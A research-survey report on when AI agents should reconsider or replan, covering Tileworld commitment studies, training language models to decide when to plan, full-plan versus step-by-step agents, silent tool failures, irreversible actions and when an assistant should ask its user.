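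A designer could add another controller to adjust how readily the robot reconsiders, and yet another to adjust that one. Parsons and colleagues mention such a "tower of meta-controllers" as a possible extension. Each level takes time to run, so the designer has to stop adding them at some point.

Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, stopped it at one level, using decision theory. They borrowed a method from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action the agent could take. The agent estimates how much better its next action would be after deliberating, subtracts the cost of the time, and deliberates if the result beats carrying on. In Tileworld, they reduced this to a short rule. The agent keeps walking as long as

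distance to its current hole < average distance to a square on the grid / estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated

Suppose the current hole is 6 steps away and the average distance is 10. If about one new hole has appeared, the right-hand side is 10 and the agent keeps walking. With two new holes, it falls to 5, which is less than 6, so the agent deliberates. The agent estimates the number of new holes from how often they usually appear, so it waits less time before deliberating when holes appear more often. As the agent gets closer to its hole, it takes more new holes to make it deliberate.

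Schut and Wooldridge tested this adaptive agent against a bold and a cautious one on a 20-by-20 grid, with 25 trials of 15,000 time steps each. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one until the world was taking about 28 steps for each step of the agent, and the cautious one did better at higher speeds. The adaptive agent beat both at every speed. As planning became slower, the cautious agent's performance fell the most. The adaptive agent then scored about the same as the bold one, but with far fewer moves.

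Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent replanned sooner when planning took longer. This seems to contradict the formula in the previous section, in which an agent waits longer before replanning if planning uses more resources. They explain that the world can change more during a long planning period. But their Tileworld rule doesn't account for the resources planning uses, so the agent had no way to save them. The result describes how the rule behaves, and is weak evidence that slow planners should replan more often.

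An agent can beat two fixed policies and still fall short of the best possible one. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons (2004) tried to measure how far short by computing the best action for every possible state of the grid. On an n-by-n grid, the agent can stand on any of n² squares, and each square either has a hole or doesn't, which gives n² × 2^(n²) states. A 4-by-4 grid has about a million states, and a 6-by-6 grid has about 2.5 trillion. Simari and Parsons put the practical limit at 4-by-4 or 5-by-5.

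For larger grids, Simari and Parsons used approximations, such as an agent that considered only the three nearest holes. On a 7-by-7 grid, the best approximation beat the adaptive agent, even when planning took the adaptive agent no time. On a 20-by-20 grid, the adaptive agent did far better in slow worlds and never did worse. Committing to one hole at a time was therefore the better method only when the grid was too large for anything close to full calculation. They call these results preliminary, and they ran only 20 trials at each speed.

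### What should count as a reason to reconsider

Tileworld's grid leaves out much of what makes reconsidering hard in ordinary work. An agent that abandons a hole wastes the steps it took toward it, but leaves no half-edited files behind. No one else has made plans that depend on the agent's, so Bratman's point about coordination doesn't affect the scores. These two omissions probably make commitment look less valuable than it is in a job like the billing migration. But the grid also has no irreversible mistakes, which makes commitment look safer than it is.

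In the simplified grid, the agent is also given every hole's position. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated forager without this advantage. Food and barriers move from day to day, and the forager is uncertain even of its own location, so its maps and plans have to tolerate errors.

In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani objects that the policies tested in Tileworld don't carry over to other tasks, and asks what should trigger the override in general. Triggering it by comparing scores works only if a higher score is always better. Suppose an agent has 97 points and needs 100 as soon as possible. A 3-point hole next to it would bring it to 100, but an override that looks for higher scores would ignore that hole. Replanning on a timer doesn't depend on the task, but it ignores what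 has changed.

Cariani rejects the obvious generalisation, which is to reconsider whenever a new option is much more desirable overall than the current one. Cariani's reason is that working out overall desirability is most of deliberation, so the override would save almost no work. Schut and Wooldridge's rule takes little enough computation, but Cariani doubts that its two quantities are good estimates of the value of deliberating. For example, the rule doesn't account for the holes' scores or how close the new holes are.

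Cariani proposes comparing options on single features that the agent already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. The override fires if, for at least one such feature i,

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ

where dᵢ scores an option on that feature and τᵢ is the feature's own threshold. In Tileworld, the features could be a hole's points and its closeness. A hole that is worth much more than the current one triggers the override, and so does one that is much closer, without any calculation of how to trade points against distance. That calculation waits until the agent deliberates. The new option must also answer the same question as the one it would replace, such as which hole to fill next.

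An override like this could fire too often if the agent tracks many features. With five independent features and a 10% chance that a typical new option stands out on each, about 41% of new options would trigger deliberation. Raising the thresholds would reduce that number, but the agent would then miss options that are moderately better in every respect. Cariani hasn't tested the proposal in simulation, and calls for comparing it with the alternatives in Tileworld and elsewhere.

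For the billing agent, the features might be the number of files left to edit, the provider's fees and whether a step can be undone. All three are easy to look up. Cariani excludes features the agent doesn't already know, so that the agent doesn't spend too long on research just to decide whether to think.

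## Training a language model to decide when to plan

Programmers wrote the replanning rules for Tileworld's agents by hand. A language model might instead learn when to replan from the results of its own choices. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) first measured how often an untrained model should plan in two simple games, then trained a smaller model to decide when to plan.

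### What a new plan is worth

At each step, the model reads a description of its surroundings, its recent history and its current plan, then writes a single piece of text that ends with one action. If the text begins with a plan, that plan replaces the old one. Otherwise, the model keeps the old plan. Paglieri and colleagues conceptually separate the decision whether to plan, the plan itself and the action, but one model produces all three. The model counts as deciding to plan when it starts its text with the marker that opens a plan.

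They call the benefit of planning the planning advantage:

planning advantage = expected reward with a new plan − expected reward with the current plan

Both terms count reward from now until the end of the game, and the first is an average over the plans the model might write. The agent should plan when the advantage is larger than the cost, which has three parts:

planning cost = tokens + delay + instability

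The token cost rises with the length of the plan. The delay cost is the harm done while the agent thinks and the world moves on. Instability is the wavering described earlier, which they model as

instability cost = k × planning frequency × (1 − average plan quality)

where k is a constant. Suppose a good planner's plans have an average quality of 0.9 and a poor planner's 0.5. Moving from a plan every four steps to a plan every step raises the good planner's cost from 0.025k to 0.1k, and the poor planner's from 0.125k to 0.5k. Every new plan is another chance to replace a sound plan with a bad one, and a poor planner takes that chance at worse odds.

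The formula is a rough sketch, and nobody calculates it during training. It also penalizes bad plans, although much of the trouble may come from plans that conflict with each other. For example, it would penalize a model every time it wrote the same mediocre plan, even though those plans never conflict. When each new chunk of movement had to fit the last, Black and colleagues' simulated robots kept improving as they replanned more often, so conflict between plans is probably the larger problem.

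The planning advantage usually grows as the current plan ages, an effect that Paglieri and colleagues call plan drift. Detailed plans go out of date fastest. For example, "take two steps north and hit the tree" is useless once a zombie stands in the way. "Get wood before dark" still holds, but it gives less guidance. A plan also loses value sooner if the world changes quickly or the planner misunderstood it.

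An agent can't know its planning advantage in advance, because it would have to write the new plan and then find out how both plans turn out. Wooldridge and Parsons's standard for deliberation has the same problem. Training avoids the calculation by rewarding the model for its results over whole stretches of play, so a habit of planning too much or too little lowers its score.

### Planning every k steps

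In the first experiment, Paglieri and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), without further training. They prompted it to plan at every step, every 2, 4, 8 or more steps, or never, and ran each version from 100 random starting positions per game.

One of the games was Crafter, which resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The game has 22 achievements, and collecting a diamond completes it. The model scored 0.379 out of 1 when it planned every four steps, 0.349 when it planned every step and 0.343 when it never planned. The best interval therefore beat both extremes by less than one achievement per game. Computation differed much more. Planning every step took about 38,800 tokens per game, compared with 11,500 for planning every four steps and 560 for never planning.

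In the other game, the agent had to reach a target node in a network but could see only the connections near its current position, so it often ran into dead ends. Here too, an intermediate planning interval did best. The researchers counted how often the agent returned to the node it had occupied two steps earlier. The agent that planned every step did this most, and the agent that never planned also did it often. The agent that planned every step also reached the target less often than agents that planned at moderate intervals.

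This backtracking is the most direct evidence for instability. But it is only a count, and an agent that takes longer to find the target has more steps in which to backtrack, so some of the extra backtracking could be a result of failure as well as a cause.

Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller and weaker model, did sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned, as the instability formula predicts for a poor planner. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the graph search when it never planned or planned every 16 steps, which nearly always meant planning only once, at the start. Paglieri and colleagues suspect that the graph was too easy for Gemini to need plans. Planning every step also hurt Gemini in Crafter, but part of that loss came from confusing the marker for a plan with markers it had learned to use for its own reasoning, rather than from wavering.

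The researchers also tried telling models to plan when necessary. The models often followed a fixed pattern instead, so the researchers turned to training.

### Examples first, then rewards

The 70-billion-parameter model played 1,024 games of Crafter as a teacher. The interval between its plans ranged from 2 to 12 steps across games, and 16 prompts varied the style of the plans. Llama-3.1-8B then learned to imitate these games. A second copy learned from the same games with the plans deleted.

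Both copies trained on the same actions, but the one that also saw the plans scored 0.343, while the other scored 0.286. The plans probably made the actions easier to learn, because ten steps east look arbitrary without the plan "go east and look for iron".

The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model played Crafter repeatedly and training strengthened the choices that led to more reward. In principle, each plan also received a penalty for the tokens it used. But when Paglieri and colleagues tried penalizing frequent planning, long answers and invalid actions, the agents often stopped planning altogether, so the main runs had no token penalty.

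The agent came to plan less often anyway. The average gap between plans rose from 13 steps to 23, while the median rose only from 12 to 14, so a few very long gaps account for much of the increase in the average.

| Model | When it planned | Score | Tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, untrained | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, untrained | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, untrained | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
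| 8B, imitation only | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, imitation only | Its own choice | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, rewards only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, rewards only | Its own choice | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, imitation and rewards | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, imitation and rewards | Its own choice | 0.387 | 1,714 |

After both kinds of training, the planning agent scored 0.089 higher than the one without plans, a difference of about two achievements. It also scored slightly higher than the best result of the 70-billion-parameter model while using 85% fewer tokens. Nearly two-thirds of its lead over the agent without plans had already appeared after imitation. Without imitation, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote a great many plans when it was free to plan, and it scored worse than the version that wrote none.

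Paglieri and colleagues had another model, GPT-5 mini, read the agent's games to check whether the agent replanned for good reasons. GPT-5 mini classified 20% of the plans as completed within 15 steps and another 41% as dropped for a good reason, such as a monster appearing, up from 16% and 35% before reinforcement learning. The agent had got somewhat better at choosing when to replan, but 39% of its plans still fell into neither group.

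How often the agent learned to plan also depended on the training settings. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In a separate test with a low penalty, the agent tended to write one plan at the start of the game without writing another later.

In other runs, the researchers restored the penalty on planning tokens. The agents wrote fewer and shorter plans, and their scores hardly changed. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a well-trained agent has absorbed the strategy and no longer needs to write it down. If so, the plans may have helped more by teaching the agent than by guiding it during play. The comparison in the table can't separate these effects, because the agent without plans also trained without them. A cleaner test would stop the trained planner from planning.

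### Plans written by people

The researchers also let a person write the plans. Before any training, the 8-billion-parameter model often responded with impossible actions and died quickly in fights. After imitation training, it played better but tended to fall back on what it had memorised. When told to mine stone, for example, it might fight nearby monsters instead.

After reinforcement learning, the agent followed people's plans reliably. One person guided it to a diamond, which no agent reached alone, by giving instructions such as "go east and look for iron". In another game, the agent followed human plans to clear a skeleton out of a cave and wall itself in for the night, which it had never done during training.

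A person and the agent needed about 20 attempts to get the diamond. Paglieri and colleagues compare the best of those games with the best of 100 games for each agent playing alone. This shows how far a person and the agent can get together, but not how often they would get that far or how much of the person's attention each game took.

Still, the person's contribution was small and specific. In one game without help, the agent collected iron for a pickaxe, then tried to make the pickaxe with no furnace within reach. The person who reached the diamond had written a plan to put the furnace close to the crafting table. A sentence like that can direct many steps, so it may be good to involve someone when an agent writes a plan.

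### Newer models reason before every action

Many current models write out reasoning before each action. Paglieri and colleagues regard this as planning at every step. If they are right, much of today's agent software plans too often.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), however, argues that step-by-step reasoning is greedy, because it picks whatever action looks best now without working out what follows. Explicitly looking even one step ahead improves on it. On this view, a model can reason before every action and still plan too little.

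In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how long a piece of reasoning stays useful. They took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, deleted all the reasoning after a chosen turn, and checked whether the model would still pick the same actions. Some reasoning supported only the next action and some supported several, which is roughly what we would expect from plan drift.

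They then trained the model to skip reasoning wherever deleting it would barely lower the probability of the current and later actions. The trained model skipped about 70% of turns in a simulated science lab, 56% in a web shop, 52% in a set of phone-style apps and 6% when answering questions by searching. Its success rate stayed within 1.4 percentage points of a model trained to reason throughout, and it used 32% to 80% fewer reasoning tokens.

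So reasoning at every turn was wasteful in these tasks but did no clear harm. The result may differ from Crafter's because Cheng and colleagues' agent can see its earlier reasoning when it reasons again, whereas the Crafter agent keeps only its latest plan and can more easily lose track of what it was doing.

In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, data tables and web research, and it learned almost the opposite of the Crafter agent's habit. At each turn, the model could make a new plan, continue the old one or act directly. After reinforcement learning, it planned on about 86% of turns, up from 84%, and its plans reached 23% further ahead on average.

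The size of a step probably explains most of this. A step in Crafter moves the player one square, and little changes. A turn in web research might return search results that overturn the agent's assumptions. An interval such as "every four steps" therefore means little outside the environment where it was measured.

Deng and colleagues also removed the option to skip planning from a version of the model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.2%, and the model used 11% more reasoning tokens. The effect was small but in the same direction as in Crafter.

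### Frontier models on robots and web links

The closest frontier-model equivalent of the Crafter experiment comes from robotics. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot arm and varied how many control steps the arm took before the model chose again. Each setting had 60 trials.

| Control steps per decision | Success |
|---|---|
| 4 | 40% |
| 8 | 58% |
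| 15 | 43% |
| 30 | 22% |

The curve has the same hump as in Crafter, but for a reason other than wavering. GPT-6 Astra chose roughly the same target position however many steps the arm had to get there. With 30 steps the arm moved slowly and could run out of time, and with 4 it often stopped short and had to repeat the move.

Wu and colleagues also had the model write a list of subtasks before starting. Success went from 65% to 62%, a difference of two trials, and each run took longer. Letting the model send several actions at once, without looking in between, did seem to help. It did this about 30% of the time, sending an average of three actions for routines such as approaching, grasping and retreating. Success rose from 83% to 90%, which could be luck with so few trials, but the average run also shortened from 14.6 minutes to 10.5. Nobody had trained GPT-6 Astra on when to commit in this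 harness, so a strong model may already have some of the judgement that the 8-billion-parameter model had to learn.

Frontier models can also stick to a failing approach for too long. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), models try to reach a target page by following links. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually started with a sensible strategy, but both got caught in loops, often moving between neighbouring pages until they ran out of steps. In nearly all of these cases, they wrote in their reasoning that they were repeating themselves but still didn't change the plan. Asking them to reconsider more often probably wouldn't help much, because they were already reconsidering.

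A separate trigger, instead of the language model, can determine when to plan. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tests an agent that works with a partner and replans only when the partner does something that contradicts the agent's expectations. In one setting, the paper compares this rule with three others, using the same kind of planner for each.

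| When the agent replanned | Replans per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The partner did something unexpected | 2 | 1,533 |
| Every ten steps | 43 | 1,490 |
| The partner finished a task or held a relevant item | 169 | 1,510 |
| A language model judged it necessary | 119 | 1,480 |

The language-model judge triggered replanning about 60 times as often as the surprise rule, which is consistent with the trouble Paglieri and colleagues had with prompts to plan when necessary. The extra replans brought no gain but did little damage, even at 169 per episode.

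Together, the newer experiments support the claim that agents often plan or reason more than they need to. They give much weaker evidence that this makes agents worse at the task. The clearest losses come from small or older models, and none of the newer experiments varies only how often a frontier model rewrites its plan.

### When the game doesn't wait

Crafter and the graph search both pause while the model thinks, so delay carries no penalty. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, with and without the pause. It compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of allowed actions in about half a second.

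GPT-6.1-sol won in five of the six games when they were paused, but when they kept running it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, while Jev averaged 13.5. As in Zheng and colleagues' fire scenes, the model that made better decisions lost because it made them too late. A replanning interval that looks best in a paused game may therefore be much too short for a slow model in a live one.

Pan and colleagues had the slower model, GPT-6.1-sol, do its reasoning between games. It studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev, such as letting go of the jump button before jumping again. New instructions replaced the old ones only if they raised Jev's score on a separate set of validation games. After two rounds, Jev's average rose to 24.2 on the test games, which were not used to choose the instructions, without any calls to the slower model during play.

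A model can also learn when to stop reasoning and act. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes training a model with 4 billion parameters to do this in games that continue while it thinks. Its performance held up as the games got faster, while other methods got worse. The training adjusts the speed of the game, which a designer can't do with the physical world, and measures time in tokens instead of seconds.

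## Planning the whole task first or one step at a time

In Crafter, a new plan every four steps worked best, but the two standard designs for language-model agents plan either one step at a time or the whole task at once. In the first, the model chooses an action, reads the result and then chooses the next, so it has a chance to notice a mistake at every step. In the second, the model writes a plan for the whole task, and the harness carries it out and asks for a new plan only if something goes wrong, which takes far fewer calls to the model.

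### ReAct: one action at a time

The one-step design comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which adds written thoughts to the agent's usual loop of actions and observations. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but the model can reread it later. This lets the model use thoughts to write a plan, change the plan or track what it has done.

Yao and colleagues tested this on PaLM-540B, a Google model, with questions that needed facts from more than one Wikipedia page. They read 100 answers from ReAct by hand and 100 from a version that reasoned without looking anything up. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of that version's failures and none of ReAct's. But faulty reasoning caused only 16% of that version's failures and 47% of ReAct's, some of which were loops in which the agent kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Overall, ReAct answered 27.4% of the questions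 correctly, compared with 29.4% for the other version.

ReAct's gains were much larger in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. However, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this success to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions. ReAct's results are therefore weak evidence that an agent needs to think again after every action.

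### Plan-and-Act: a full plan, revised after every step

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) falls between the two designs. A planner model writes a plan for the whole task, and an executor model turns the current step into clicks and typing on a web page. After each of the executor's steps, the planner rewrites the rest of the plan.

Suppose a user asks the agent to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The first plan can't include that person's name, so it can only direct the executor to open the list of contributors, find the top one and follow them. Once the list is open, the planner can add the person's name. The rewritten plan also works as a memory, because it carries forward the information the agent has found.

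Erdogan and colleagues tested the design on 165 tasks on websites such as Reddit and GitLab. An executor trained to work without a planner completed 37.0% of them. The rate was 43.6% with a fixed plan and 53.9% with a plan revised at every step. Adding written reasoning before each plan and action raised it to 57.6%. But the plans had to be good. With a planner that had no special training, the same kind of executor completed only 23.6% of the tasks, far fewer than with no planner.

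The gain of about 17 tasks from revision doesn't show that an agent should revise its plan at every step. The planner that revised had extra training in revision, and it was compared with a planner that never changed its plan, even when a search came back empty. An agent that revised only after such failures might have done just as well with fewer calls. Erdogan and colleagues list replanning after every action as a drawback because it slows the agent down, and they suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

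An agent that writes a full plan may still react one step at a time. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that nothing in the usual planner-and-executor design forces the executor to follow the plan.

### Full plans that the agent repairs when a step fails

In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that Plan-and-Act left out. Their full-plan agent writes every tool call in advance. The harness runs the calls in order and goes back to the model only if a call returns no valid result. The model then sees everything that has happened so far and replans the rest of the task.

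One of their examples is the question "Which company has more employees, Google or the parent company of Instagram?" The full plan has four tool calls:

1. Look up Google.
2. Look up Instagram.
3. Find the parent company of the result of call 2.
4. Compare the number of employees for the results of calls 1 and 3.

Call 4 refers to the result of call 3 by its number, so the model can write the whole plan before any call identifies the parent company as Meta. The calls form a graph, with an arrow from each call to any call that needs its result. The longest chain is calls 2, 3 and 4, so the graph's depth is three. Its breadth, the number of calls divided by the depth, is 4/3. If every call works, the full-plan agent uses the model once to plan all the calls, while a step-by-step agent uses it at least four times and rereads the descriptions of all its tools each time.

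Otani and colleagues used 929 questions from KQA Pro, which draws on the database Wikidata, and 1,115 from three question sets based on another database, Freebase. They also built 1,000 tasks, each combining up to five questions from HotpotQA, which require searching Wikipedia. They ran GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash three times in each setting. The table averages the results over the four models.

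| Questions | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, step by step | Input tokens per task, full plan | Input tokens per task, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 86% | 86% | 24,900 | 90,400 |
| GrailQA (Freebase) | 77% | 73% | 14,100 | 33,100 |
| WebQSP (Freebase) | 78% | 77% | 6,200 | 20,900 |
| GraphQ (Freebase) | 65% | 60% | 17,700 | 35,800 |
| Combined HotpotQA | 56% | 58% | 26,100 | 43,600 |

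Overall, the full-plan agent was about as accurate as the step-by-step agent and used a third to a half as many tokens. Their accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Among the exceptions, Qwen3 scored 62% on HotpotQA when planning step by step and 52% with full plans, while Gemini scored 15 points higher with full plans on GrailQA and 17 points higher on GraphQ. Both designs did worse on deeper and broader graphs, but step-by-step planning wasn't generally better on them.

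Otani and colleagues think full plans are seen as brittle because many earlier studies didn't let the agent repair them. Such studies compare an agent that can react to errors with one that can't, then attribute the difference to planning ahead. When a call fails, a full-plan agent with repair has the same record of actions and results to work from as a step-by-step agent, but it doesn't consult the model while calls are succeeding. The fixed plans in Erdogan and colleagues' experiment couldn't be repaired either.

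The repair also remained effective when Otani and colleagues made the tools stricter. Normally, software matched a model's request for "employees" to a database field named "employee_counts". When they turned off this matching or limited the Wikipedia search to one result, both designs usually lost similar amounts of accuracy.

Step-by-step agents were more likely to get stuck. When each search returned only one result, Gemini repeated an identical tool call in 67% of the HotpotQA tasks when it worked step by step, but in only 14% when it wrote full plans. In one task it kept searching for the occupations of the film director John Schlesinger after the search had failed. Otani and colleagues suspect that replanning all the way to the goal pushes a model to change its approach, while a model that only picks the next action can easily pick the same one again. Yao and colleagues had seen similar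 loops four years earlier.

The questions were well defined and the data was stable, and Otani and colleagues expect that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploratory work. Chen and colleagues think the result challenges the use of step-by-step planning as the default, and say that no study has yet cleanly tested whether predictability determines which design works better.

### What the agent assumes about things it hasn't seen

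An agent that plans a whole task in advance has to make assumptions about parts of the world it hasn't seen. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied how much information the agent had. Their conservative agent plans only as far as its observations allow, then looks around and extends the plan. Their aggressive agent fills every gap with an assumption, plans all the way to the goal, and replans when the simulator rejects an action.

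In one task, the agent had to fetch a coin from a building with nine rooms. It knew which room held the coin but not how the rooms connected. In some runs, the aggressive agent also received ten statistics about the layouts, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of buildings. In the other task, based on ALFWorld, the agent had to move an object such as a pair of slippers between rooms in a five-room home. It received no statistics but could use common sense about where people keep things.

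Huang and colleagues ran 100 problems of each kind. The table averages three models for the coin search and two for the household tasks. In nearly every failed attempt, the plan ended in a rejected action.

| Task | Agent | Success | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Conservative | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Coin | Aggressive, no statistics | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
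| Coin | Aggressive, with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Household | Conservative | 100% | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| Household | Aggressive | 99% | 2.8 | 3.7 |

Nearly every run succeeded, so the designs differ in how many calls and failed attempts they needed. Without statistics, making assumptions saved only about half a call per problem and led to nearly three failed attempts. With statistics, the aggressive agent used about 40% fewer calls than the conservative one. But the conservative agent never received the statistics, so some of that saving may come from better information rather than from planning further ahead. Testing an agent that used the statistics only to choose which room to explore next would separate the two effects, but Huang and colleagues leave that test for later.

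The coin search also included two mixed strategies. An agent that started aggressive and became conservative after a set number of failures averaged 1.1 failed attempts and 2.9 calls with the statistics, which is a reasonable compromise. When the model could choose how much to assume, it averaged 1.4 failed attempts and 2.5 calls, so it behaved almost exactly like the aggressive agent.

The models treated the statistics almost as facts. Huang and colleagues saw this in another version of the experiment, where the model wrote a formal description of the building and a conventional solver worked out the route. The higher the stated probability of a connection, the more often the model wrote it into the description as if it were certain. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes included a likely connection that it had already seen was missing. The format probably contributed, because the description could only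 include a connection or leave it out, with no way to give its probability. Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the test problems themselves, so they were perfectly accurate. The experiment doesn't show how much worse the agent would do with misleading statistics, but an agent that treats likely connections as certain would probably do badly.

### When a failure produces no error

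Both of these agents replan when a tool or simulator reports a failure. The choice between full plans and step-by-step planning therefore depends heavily on whether a mistake triggers an error message.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with a 4% chance of an error message and a 1% chance of a wrong result that looks fine. A full-plan agent that repairs its plan after each error needs about two model calls on average, while a step-by-step agent needs about 21. But the full-plan agent has an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong result that never triggers a repair. Whether making fewer calls is worth that risk depends on how the unnoticed results affect the rest of the task.

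Hidden mistakes did little harm in the coin search. In a fifth of the aggressive agents' planning rounds, a move succeeded but took the agent into a different room from the one in its plan. Almost all of these rounds (99.5%) still ended in a rejected action, because an agent in the wrong room would try to go through a door that wasn't there. The rejection revealed the mistake, usually within a step or so.

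Business software often doesn't report when a request has gone wrong. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four versions of a search to the same commercial data service. A correctly written search for vice-presidents at companies in a certain size range returned 28,417 results. Writing the range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884, exactly as many as leaving the range out, so the service had apparently ignored it. Writing "vice_president" where the service expected "vp" returned none. All four responses reported success. An agent that replans when a search returns nothing would catch the "vice_president" error, but it would carry on with the 160,884 results from the hyphen error.

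A wrong value like that can spread through the task. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of agents with large collections of tools, agents never passed an error message on as input to a later tool, but they did pass on plausible wrong values and treated them as evidence. Each later call could look reasonable while taking the agent further from a solution.

Step-by-step agents read every result but can still miss a wrong one. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models that called one tool at a time, and planted a single fault in most trials. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of trials with no planted fault, so some of that 59% were probably false alarms. Telling the agent to check each result made no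 difference, and models that reasoned at length before acting noticed fewer faults than their simpler versions.

The wrong values had no clear effect on the outcomes of Kraishan's tasks, perhaps because only the tool's report was wrong and the underlying data stayed correct. The models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were also fairly old, and newer ones may notice more. Still, agents can clearly read a result without checking it, and step-by-step planning protects less against hidden failures than the extra work it takes would suggest.

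### Writing down what should happen

An agent can do better by predicting the result of each action before taking it. In *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026), the model writes up to five actions at once, with a short description of what should happen after each. A small program compares each description with the actual result. If they don't match, the agent drops the remaining actions and replans. Some actions, such as looking inside a cupboard, are meant to find something out, so the agent makes no prediction for them and replans afterward, because it based any later actions in the batch on a guess about what it would find.

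Zhu and colleagues compared this with replanning only after reported failures. Predictions raised the score by 3.7 points (five of 134 tasks) in ALFWorld and by 5.2 points in ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab. Each comparison used only one model, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Across all their models, the agent with predictions scored about the same as ReAct and used 29% to 35% fewer tokens, weighted by price.

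In these simulations, replanning only on errors reduced accuracy somewhat, while Otani and colleagues generally found no such loss. The difference may come from the tasks. In Otani and colleagues' databases, a badly written call often returns nothing, which counts as a failure. In a simulated home or lab, an action can run without an error and still leave things in a state the plan didn't allow for.

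A prediction only helps if the agent knows roughly what a correct result looks like. In Ye and Dang's example, the agent would need some idea of how many vice-presidents to expect. It might do better to repeat the search without the size range and see whether the number changes. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) has the harness check every tool result and block those that fail twice. With faults in a quarter of cases, this cut the share of wrong answers from about 25% to 3.3%. The check stops wrong answers but doesn't find the right ones, so the agent answered only 67% of the tasks and someone still has to handle the rest.

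### Actions that can't be undone

All of these triggers fire after the agent has acted. This did no harm in Huang and colleagues' simulators, where a rejected action changed nothing and the agent tried again. They recommend aggressive planning where a wrong step is easy to reverse, such as a wrong click on a familiar website, and conservative planning where failures are expensive or permanent, such as in a laboratory procedure. They haven't tested this advice in either setting.

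Conservative planning may not be enough for permanent actions. Suppose the billing agent from the first section deletes the old card tokens because it believes the new provider has received every card. The deletion succeeds, so the result looks correct both to a step-by-step agent and to one that checks results against its predictions. But if 300 cards never arrived, no later plan can recover them from the deleted tokens. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a result can match its prediction even when the strategy is wrong, and that their check can't prevent irreversible errors.

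Before the deletion, the agent has to test the belief that the deletion depends on. It could count the cards at both providers and charge a few through the new one. It could still write a full plan and pause only before the few permanent steps, which would keep most of the savings Otani and colleagues found.

The agent can't check some of those beliefs by searching the systems it has access to. The company may need the old tokens to refund last month's customers, or may have promised the old provider that it would keep them until Friday. No tool call will return an error about either, so the agent would have to ask someone before it deletes anything.

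## LookOut and Electric Elves: assistants that calculated when to ask

An agent that asks about every doubtful step makes fewer mistakes, but its questions can take up much of the user's day. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) showed how to weigh mistakes against interruptions, and built the calculation into LookOut, an assistant that scheduled meetings from e-mail in Microsoft Outlook. In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California gave its members assistants known as Electric Elves. These assistants also had to decide when to ask, but waiting for a user's answer often kept the user's colleagues waiting too.

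### Acting, asking or doing nothing

LookOut read each e-mail when the user opened it. If the message seemed to propose a meeting, LookOut could fill in a draft appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or leave the user alone. A text classifier estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz had trained it on about 500 messages that required using the calendar and 500 that didn't.

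The value of each choice depends on whether the user wants the action:

expected value = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if not wanted)

The assistant works this out for all three choices and picks the highest. The values in the following table are this report's own example.

| Choice | Value if wanted | Value if not wanted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.2p |
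| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.8p |

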